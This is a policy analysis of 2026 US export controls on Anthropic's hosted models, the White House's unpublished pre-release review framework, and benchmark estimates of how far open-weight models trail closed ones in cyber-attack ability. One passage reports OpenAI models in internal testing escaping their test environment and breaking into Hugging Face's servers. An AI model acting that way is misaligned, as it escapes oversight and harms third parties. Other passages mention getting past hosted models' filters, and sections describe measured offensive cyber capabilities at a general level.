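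Lutnick cited two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b). Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, the bureau can require a licence for "specific exports" if there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries will benefit. The countries are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and those in two further groups, and the regulation also lists agencies in Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. The bureau presumes it will refuse such applications, so Anthropic was unlikely to regain its customers by applying for licences.

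Mayer Brown, a law firm, accepts that the models' reported skill at attacking software gives Commerce some factual basis for fearing their use by foreign military intelligence. But it found no precedent for using a rule about named countries to require a licence for everyone abroad. Commerce could reply that a Russian intelligence officer can open an account from anywhere, and that Anthropic did not know its users' nationalities. That is a reasonable argument for restricting the public service, but a much weaker one for restricting Anthropic's own foreign employees, whom the company could identify.

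The other provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of a statute that directs the Commerce Secretary to control exports of emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. The statute expressly allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", which is what Lutnick did. But this power covers only technology that the government has already identified through a process that involves several departments and must include a period for public comment.

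The House members asked whether Commerce had gone through that process. Kessler testified in July that the letter had not undergone interagency review and that the law did not require it. His answer addresses how BIS sends a letter, but not whether the government had ever identified this kind of AI model as an emerging technology, as the statute requires. If it had not, the statute probably could not support the order, and Commerce would have to rely on the military-intelligence rule alone.

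Both provisions give Commerce power over exports, re-exports and transfers. To use either against Anthropic's customers, Commerce must also show that letting someone use a hosted model counts as one of the three.

### Weights and replies as exports

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export to include sending an item out of the United States "in any manner" and releasing technology or source code (the version of a program that people write and read) to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call such a release a deemed export, because the law treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The bureau's *§ 734.15 Release* says that a release includes letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals the technology or source code, and exchanging either in speech or writing.

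Commerce would therefore have to prove different things depending on where the user is, although in either case the user receives only the model's reply. If someone uses Fable 5 in Paris, Commerce would have to prove that something controlled left the United States. If a French student uses it in Boston, Commerce would have to prove that the exchange released technology or source code.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, says the weights are the part of a model that most clearly fits export law's definition of controlled technology. But a hosted model's weights stay on the provider's servers, so controlling them would not affect ordinary users, but mainly foreign employees who handle the weights. Rozenshtein warns that this could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worry the government and, in the longer run, make it harder for American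 AI companies to hire from abroad.

The law is not quite settled even for those employees. The EAR define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not say what other item the models were needed for. A court might also compare weights to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule covers source code "but not object code". If that comparison held, showing the weights to a foreign employee in California would not be a deemed export, although sending them abroad could still be an ordinary export.

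Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it a considerable stretch to call use of the model a release of its weights. BIS explained when it revised its definitions in 2016 that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily release the technology inside it, and neither does merely having potential access, because the technology has to be revealed. Fable 5 users do not see the model's weights, architecture or source code.

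Commerce could argue instead that Anthropic exports the replies. A reply reaches the user, so this argument doesn't require stretching the meaning of "release". Rozenshtein suggests that some replies could count as technology if they contain information needed to develop or use controlled tools for cyberattacks. A working exploit for an unknown flaw is the most plausible example. The argument is therefore stronger for Mythos 5, which had its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, than for Fable 5, whose filters were meant to stop such replies.

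However, it is a poor basis for barring people from the whole model. A summary of a contract is not technology in this sense, and the 2016 rule states explicitly that information outside the definition is not subject to the EAR. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick's letter targeted the two models and did not mention individual replies or the controlled items they might help to produce. Future replies do not exist yet, so users have at most potential access to them. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have to defend a total ban as a precaution, needed because Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous replies. The legal argument would then depend on the same disputed facts about the jailbreak.

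An older export-control dispute also concerned where defensive work ends. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which a group of countries coordinates export controls, added "intrusion software" to its lists. Moussouris, who later served on the US expert group that renegotiated the text, says the wording accidentally covered people who were reporting flaws or responding to attacks. Winning exemptions for them took years. If Commerce treated a model's replies as controlled technology, it would face the same difficulty with every reply that explains a flaw in order to fix it.

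### Distillation and earlier rules on cloud services

Commerce's remaining argument is that a foreign company could use distillation to acquire some of Fable 5's ability without seeing the weights. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek do this. On this view, giving people access to the model hands over the technology, only more slowly.

Distillation can transfer a model's abilities abroad, but treating access to a model as an export for that reason does not fit the existing rules well. People can sometimes reverse-engineer a program's source code from its object code, but BIS excludes object code from the deemed-export rule. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that if the possibility of laborious extraction does not make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation should not make using a model one. Distillation also recovers less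 of the original, since it produces a different model with its own weights.

Commerce could argue that distillation may be riskier than reverse engineering because it may be much easier to automate. It could also point out that the exclusion for object code only helps with foreign users inside the United States, since sending object code abroad can still be an export. But it would still have to explain why an ordinary customer who asks a few questions a day is exporting a model that only a large, organised campaign could copy.

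For users abroad, the most important precedents concern cloud computing. BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 did not treat remote use of software as an export, so long as the provider transferred no technology or source code. Mayer Brown says that companies across the industry have relied on these opinions, which were still on BIS's website in June. Lutnick's letter treated access through an API as a controlled release without explaining why AI models should be different.

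An agency can change its interpretation of its own rules, and a model that writes exploits on request raises concerns that an online spreadsheet does not. But a new interpretation could affect far more than two models. Mayer Brown warns that the same reasoning might apply to any cloud product with foreign users, especially tools that look for software flaws. Commerce may also have meant something narrower, to restrict only these models' ability to help with attacks.

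### The exception for published software

The EAR do not apply to most software and technology that is already public. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) calls an item "published" if it is not classified and the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on an open website is enough. One commenter on the draft called this a loophole, but BIS kept the provision, with an exception for certain encryption software.

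*Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes this exception as a plausible defense for Anthropic, which says that it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. But those people could only use Fable 5, not obtain a copy or pass one on, so the exception fits open weights much better, as a later section explains. The exception still creates a problem for Commerce. If answering a prompt releases the model to the user, as Lutnick assumed in his letter, then Anthropic had been releasing Fable 5 to the general public since 9 June. Commerce would have to argue that giving users access to a model exports it without making it public.

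The exception may also weaken the argument that replies are controlled technology. Anthropic said on 12 June that the flaws in the demonstration were already known. If they were publicly documented, a description of them would probably count as published information, but new exploit code would not.

The law behind US economic sanctions has a related protection for "informational materials" such as publications, at 50 U.S.C. 1702(b). *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes it as a limit that the EAR lack. However, section 4817, which Lutnick cited, prohibits the Secretary from using that section's powers over any technology "described in section 1702(b)". The protection might therefore apply to one of the letter's two grounds, if a court accepted that an AI model or its replies are informational materials.

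### The AI Diffusion Rule and the Remote Access Security Act

Commerce had regulated exports of AI models before, as Chris McGuire pointed out on ChinaTalk. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put the weights of certain advanced models on the public control list. In May 2025 the Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule and announced that it would rescind it, saying the rule "would have stifled American innovation". The November 2026 chip rule removed the entry for weights from the list.

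This history makes the June order harder to defend. The earlier rule covered model weights but not the use of hosted models, so Lutnick's letter went further than a rule his own department had rejected as too burdensome. Because Commerce had decided not to enforce that rule, it also had no working list entry to use against Anthropic. An "is informed" letter was the quickest substitute, but it gave other developers no way to tell which models might be next. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead have used a temporary category on the control list and published the technical thresholds that worried it. Every developer could then have checked its own models.

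The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but the bill was still pending at the end of June. It would let BIS regulate remote access to items covered by the EAR. Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that BIS does not yet have this power, and Rozenshtein says the House thought it necessary because export controls had not traditionally covered foreign use of American online software. The bill is fair evidence of how lawmakers understood the law, but not proof, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt and only one chamber had passed this one. The cloud opinions are stronger evidence because they come from BIS.

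The Commerce Department's November rule regulates remote use of chips through the exporters of the hardware, so a physical shipment still triggers the licence requirement. A similar rule would not work for a hosted AI model, because hosting involves no shipment that could trigger a licence requirement.

The Treasury's sanctions powers would not have been an easy substitute, although sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services and so seem closer to what Lutnick wanted. Those powers come from a different statute, which has its own protection for informational materials, and *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds no equivalent there to the "is informed" letter.

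### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but it objected that the order followed no transparent process set out in law. The company accepts that the government should be able to stop unsafe releases, and days before the letter Amodei had published an essay calling for such a power. He wanted it to depend on outside assessment and to include protection against political favouritism.

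Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the US government on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. The American legal-technology company, which has employees in Canada, asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction against enforcement, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and called the damage to its business "existential". It claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that Fable 5 and its replies were protected informational materials.

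Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Legion's lawyers confirm the dismissal in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, where Shutzer says the suit was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The court never decided whether using a hosted model is an export or whether Lutnick's two grounds were valid.

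A future order might be less disruptive for Americans. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic can sort its users by nationality next time, it could exclude only foreign users, who would then have fewer American customers supporting them. The threat of another order also gives the government leverage over other developers. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next company cooperate with a review process that was officially voluntary. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

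## Government review before a model is released

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, asks developers to show the government their strongest models before outside partners or the public can use them. The export order against Anthropic came ten days later, while officials were still writing the rules for these reviews. The two measures have separate legal bases, but a developer deciding whether to cooperate with a review has to consider both.

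### What the order asks of developers

The White House order applies to "covered frontier models", which it does not define. Section 3 directs several agencies to build a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to decide how high a model must score to be covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, makes that decision after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. Ability in other dangerous fields, such as biology, does not count. The agencies may share their assessments with developers, but a company that has not received one cannot check its own model against the threshold, which is secret.

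Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may then have the model before the public does, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days, although news reports often describe the 30 days as the wait before public release.

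An earlier draft of the executive order would have given the government 90 days. Sean Cooksey, managing director at the lobbying firm BGR and a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter period "a minor win for the tech industry" and thought the order was otherwise much the same as the drafts (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026).

The order does not specify whose staff will run the tests. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the design of the process, and the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, has a consulting role. The order also gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners beyond the aims of promoting "secure innovation" and protecting critical infrastructure. A separate section directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and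 local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Project Glasswing had mostly left out organisations of that size.

The same section created a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The White House launched it on 14 July under the name GOLD EAGLE.

### GPT-5.6 and the first approved users

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models went through an improvised version of this process five weeks before the framework existed. The administration asked OpenAI to limit the release, and on 26 June the company opened the models to roughly 20 organisations. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports that government officials had to approve the users one by one. *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), a court filing by Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, calls the arrangement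 a private agreement between OpenAI and the government. The filing makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it but does not know it first-hand.

OpenAI objected to the arrangement but complied. The GPT-5.6 preview began on 26 June, and OpenAI opened the models to everyone on 9 July. The Commerce Department also let selected organisations return to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 26 June, so by the end of the month officials were approving individual users of both companies' strongest models.

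### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the seven-page framework on time and dated it 31 July. On 4 August the Office of the National Cyber Director went through it with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. According to 高, participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, and the White House had not put a single department or official in charge.

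Only participating companies would receive details of the framework, and the order does not require publication, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was also unclear whether any allied governments could qualify as trusted partners. An official told Reuters that the tests would measure hacking ability but did not say what metrics the government would use or how it would report results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026).

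Outside researchers had a practical reason to want those details. In July, OpenAI models in internal testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Protect Democracy argues that people working to prevent a repeat cannot tell whether the government tests for this kind of behaviour. The order mentions only cyber ability, not a model's tendency to use that ability without permission. A review shortly before release might also come too late, because the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing.

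Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The first 132 pages it received were almost entirely blacked out, as screenshots in Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) show. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 further records it had found, including the framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

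The government's reasons for withholding the framework are hard to reconcile with its earlier statements. In August a White House official accepted that the framework was unclassified, but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In October the government withheld it partly under an exemption for classified national-security information. It may have classified the document in the meantime, or the official may have been wrong. When asked for records of the legal authority behind the framework, the government cited a draft executive order from May and withheld that too.

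### Signs of use since August

The index of withheld records is still good evidence that the government has used the process. Between 25 June and 17 September, it lists 28 messages to AI companies that name trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government says it drew the partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. That suggests developers propose customers and officials approve them, so a small organisation that is not already a customer may have little chance of being considered.

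Approvals therefore began before the framework was complete and continued for nearly seven weeks afterwards. The last message came two days after Protect Democracy narrowed its request, and later ones may be absent only because officials had already searched their files.

Bot Mutiny adds that the government's letter does not identify the companies or the models. The messages stop in September, so they do not show whether the government reviewed Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. Protect Democracy believes the government applies the framework to every new frontier release, but its complaint dates from 1 September and contains no direct proof.

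In November the Associated Press reported that officials at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI centre, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*AP sources*, 2026, carried by PBS News). CAISSI appears to be a new name for CAISI, which tested Fable 5's safeguards during the export dispute. If its staff also work on reviews before release, the White House could influence findings that nobody outside the process can check.

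### Can a developer refuse?

On paper, a developer can decline the review. Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But this limits only what section 3 authorises. Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including Commerce's export powers. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce against the government, so a developer could not go to court simply because officials had treated the review as compulsory.

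Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the result a system of soft compliance. Once the White House decides that a model is a national-security risk, she said, the company cannot realistically refuse. The timing of the GPT-5.6 preview supports her view. The export order against Anthropic was two weeks old and still in force when the preview began, so OpenAI knew how damaging a dispute with the government could be. Kessler later made the connection explicit when he spoke to Congress about the "tools" available to his bureau.

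The threat is limited because Commerce's legal grounds for the June order were doubtful and it withdrew the order after 18 days. A company that fought a similar order might well win. But a court case could take months, while the GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13 days, so most commercial developers would probably cooperate even if they expected to win. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's note to clients, also warns that participation may become an industry norm. That would put pressure on developers even without a government threat.

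Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators asked the White House to explain its standards for evaluating models and why it had restricted Anthropic's. They wanted Congress to write public rules instead. The large developers also want changes, but different ones. Anthropic supports mandatory testing and letting the government block dangerous models. OpenAI wants a single federal standard that replaces state laws. Google has proposed an independent body, backed by industry and supervised by the government, to check voluntary safety audits.

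### The exemption for open-weight models

The reviews apparently leave out open-weight models, according to three people familiar with the policy who spoke to POLITICO (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Two people with knowledge of the August meeting, cited by 高, said Trump's advisers stated that the government would not begin voluntary tests of open-weight models for now. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) also describes the framework as covering models whose developers do not release their code. The order does not distinguish between open and hosted models, so the exemption rests on these reports and on a document the public cannot read.

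The exemption mainly saves time for American developers of open models. The developer of a covered hosted model may give the government access to it for 30 days, then give trusted partners access for a further period. An exempt developer can publish its model as soon as it is ready and does not have to give officials a list of its customers.

The exemption also means that most open-model developers have had no part in writing the rules. Nvidia and some other large companies with an interest in open weights attended the August meeting, and Axios reports that participants discussed open-source models there. Smaller developers had no such opportunity. Stan (2026) says in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the White House to publish the framework.

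People who write open-source software may never train a model, but early access to a strong hosted one would help them find flaws in their code before attackers do. Protect Democracy says these programmers seem to have no way of becoming trusted partners. Exempting open-weight models from review does not help them get early access.

Open-model developers also cannot be sure the exemption will last. The advisers' reported wording was explicitly temporary, and officials could change the unpublished framework without telling anyone outside it. An exemption from voluntary review also does not protect a developer from export law or other legal powers. A company might therefore start training a model it plans to publish and learn near the end that the government now expects a review.

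### Should open models be exempt?

The exemption's supporters can argue that open models are less dangerous because they are weaker. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that these models do not yet match the best American hosted ones, so reviewing them might delay useful software for little gain in security. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have used an open-weight alliance to oppose early restrictions on models. They argue that open models increase competition and help defenders, and that restrictions would leave the market to a few closed developers. A voluntary American review would not bind Chinese developers such as Moonshot, so any delay would fall mainly on their American competitors.

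The weakness of open models is a less persuasive reason to exempt them than it seems, because the NSA's threshold already takes ability into account. A weak open model would fall below the threshold without an exemption, although an exemption would save its developer from having to ask. The exemption matters more for open models strong enough to be covered, and a review could also be most useful for those models. Developers cannot recall published weights, so any review that might lead them to hold a model back has to happen before publication.

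Such a review would be practical. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model for 11 days before publishing the weights, and an American developer could give government testers access in the same way.

Competition from China is a better argument for the exemption. If a Chinese company is about to publish an equally strong model, delaying an American one gives defenders only a little extra time. But a review can be useful even without delaying publication, because the government could use the model to find flaws in important systems and warn their owners. The order's text already allows officials to offer open-model developers an optional review with an agreed publication date.

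The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes two changes to the review process. The first would add an outside check for mistakes by the NSA director, who has authority both to set the standard for covered models and to decide which models meet it. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, and government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation accepts that this would add time and cost, but considers both manageable because the centres already have secure facilities and technical staff.

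These centres do not depend on money from the developers they would assess, so they should have little reason to favour those developers. They would be less independent of the government, because they work for the agencies that run the reviews, and the NSA is part of the department that would appoint the centres.

The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. Maintainers of widely used open-source software could then argue for access by citing how many critical systems run their code. Developers of open-weight models would still need the government to publish the terms of their exemption, including the level of ability, if any, at which it ends.

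## How far open models trail restricted ones

People who want to exempt open-weight models from government review argue that these models are weaker than the best hosted ones. To measure the lag, researchers test an open model, find the earliest closed model that scored at least as well, and calculate the time between their release dates.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applied this method to scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model on 3 December, and Raschka put its lag on that day at 93 days. Unlike the lag at release, the current lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model.

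Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, and its weights came out on 1 December. Claude Fable 5 had reached that score 175 days before that release, so someone who wants to run an American open-weight model is about six months behind. Raschka counted only closed models that the public could use, and acknowledges that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

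### The leading open models

Chinese companies made most of the strongest open-weight models of 2026. DeepSeek released V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, in April. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. Both use the same base model of 700 billion parameters, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3, published on 27 July, is four times that size. According to Tunguz, Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters, on 19 July and intended to publish its weights.

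There were fewer American models of this size. In *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, Dubach mentions Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion of them for each token. Ergo has 1.1 trillion and uses 55 billion.

A larger model is not always better at a given task. In September CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI centre, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity, although the larger Kimi K3 was already out.

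### The British cybersecurity tests

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far open models trail restricted ones in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and two kinds of test.

The first consisted of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. AISI rated 18 of them as suitable for a technical person without security expertise, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

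The second kind of test used cyber ranges, simulated computer networks with weaknesses built in. A model has to plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at such attacks.

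AISI combined these results to estimate that GLM-5.2 lags by four to seven months. It gives the ranges less weight because it has fewer of them, and because when a model stalls, it is unclear whether it lacks the security skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. The ranges also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly because it made no special effort to get the best out of them, and better scaffolding might have raised their scores.

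### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave a longer estimate in October. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimated that GLM-5.3 was level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 scores 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4 (March), 162 for GPT-5.5 (April) and 165 for Claude Mythos Preview (April) (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

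The Epoch and AISI estimates are closer than they look, because Epoch counted back from October, when GLM-5.3 was already two months old, while AISI counted from each open model's release. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Of the models just listed, the first to score at least 160 was Mythos Preview, on 7 April, so the lag at release was just over four months. If withheld models are excluded, the match is GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, and the lag is under four months.

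| Source | Ability tested | Open model | Matched to | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | Narrow cybersecurity tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months at release |
| AISI, July | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months at release |
| Barry, October | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of March and April | 6–7 months in mid-October |
| Raschka, December | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Fable 5.1 | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December |
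| Raschka, December | General ability | Ergo | Fable 5 | 175 days at release, 177 on 3 December |

Counting withheld models adds only 16 days to the gap in this case, because OpenAI released a model of similar ability soon after Mythos Preview. Counting them makes a bigger difference for writing exploits. ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and scores how powerful an attack it can build. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports scores of 57% for Mythos Preview, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2. An open model could therefore catch up with every model on sale and still be well behind the one Anthropic had withheld.

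The measured gap between open and restricted models can depend more on the choice of tasks than on the choice of dates. In July, Kimi K3 scored 57 on Artificial Analysis' general index, against 60 for Claude Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench that month, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. The top US models took full control of the target program in an average of 20 of 41 cases, and Kimi K3 did so in none. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain part of the difference, since Anthropic's filters block the answers from which another model could learn to write exploits.

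The gap between open and restricted models can differ even between two cybersecurity tests. Z.ai reports that its GLM-5.3 slightly beat Claude Mythos 5 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, by 84.5% to 83.8%, but scored 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0% on ExploitBench. If those figures are right, a defender who mainly needs to find flaws loses much less by using an open model than a penetration tester who has to prove that the flaws are exploitable.

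The result also depends on how much work the tester lets each model do. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6, the February model, up to step 11 and then stalled, so with a smaller token limit the two would have looked equal. An equal budget in dollars would favour open models, because a user could run them more often for the same money. At list prices, a full run cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

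The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's general index gave Kimi K2.6, an open model from April, a score of 151.6, with an error range of 148 to 159. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150, and GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scored 158. That range alone is consistent with a lag of eight months or no lag. The errors are probably correlated to some extent, which would make comparisons between models more reliable than single scores, but the tests still don't justify stating the lag to the day.

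### How long an excluded user waits

If the lag of four to seven months that AISI found applied to Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, an open-weight model of the same ability would appear between early August and early November. AISI did not make this prediction, and it warned that its result could not show whether open developers would match the unusually large jump seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

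In AISI's April tests, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *AI cyber capabilities cross the 32-step attack line*. Kimi K3, published on 27 July, completed an average of 17 steps and finished the attack in 1 of 10 attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

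GLM-5.3 came closer in August, just over four months after Mythos Preview. On 29 September, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had publicly predicted that this ability would spread, so its judgement is not neutral. However, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. That is strong evidence that it can build real attacks, although it could use the fixes to locate the flaws. GLM-5.3 still scored five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch's index.

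The clearest match is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, three days before the seven months were up. In December AISI tested it on three new ranges with stronger defences, including real-time antivirus software. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first open-weight model to reach that level. On one range it completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, against 2 of 10 for Mythos 5, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Neither model completed the hardest range. The two are clearly close, though one extra success in ten attempts does not show that Kimi K3.1 Pro is the better attacker.

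Mythos 5, the June model, was modestly better at such work than Mythos Preview, so an open model that equals Mythos 5 has very probably passed Mythos Preview's April level. The estimate of August to November held up, though the exact month depends on whether GLM-5.3 was good enough to count. The comparison specifies April because Anthropic kept improving Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that by May a newer version was completing The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts.

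Most people whom Anthropic excluded in April had to wait longer for an open model than for Fable 5, which became generally available after 63 days, on 9 June, though the export order then interrupted access until 1 July. GPT-5.5 had already been on sale since 23 April. An open equal took 129 days to arrive if GLM-5.3 counts as one, and 211 days if only Kimi K3.1 Pro does.

The comparison is different for security workers, because Fable 5's filters held back the ability they needed and Anthropic didn't open applications for its less restricted models until 6 October. Before then, a small penetration-testing firm outside Project Glasswing could have downloaded GLM-5.3 if it owned or rented the hardware. OpenAI's scheme for verified defenders was probably quicker for those it accepted.

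Attackers also had to wait for open models, unless they could get past the filters on hosted ones. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42. Anthropic had predicted that many other companies would need six to twelve months to have models of this class. Moonshot published one five months after that prediction.

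Raschka's figure of 64 days is much shorter than any of these waits for an open model because it measures the gap to the newest closed model that Kimi K3.1 Pro could match. Kimi K3.1 Pro also scored above Fable 5, and was probably the first open model to do so. Anyone who wanted an open model as good as Fable 5 therefore waited almost five months, from 9 June to 4 November. Open models improve in large steps, so a closed model released just after one can stay ahead for much longer than the published lag.

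### Scores tuned to the tests

Developers can train for public tests, or accidentally train on text that contains the answers. If open developers do this more than closed ones, public tests will understate how far open models lag. Z.ai said GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, an unpublished test that involves rewriting a program in another programming language.

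CAISI's scores suggest how large the effect might be. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public coding test, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench they scored 42% and 78%. Tuning could explain the wider gap on PortBench, but so could a difference in the skills tested or the tendency of strong models to score close together on easy tests. On one public maths test, GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview both scored above 94%, with GLM-5.2 slightly ahead.

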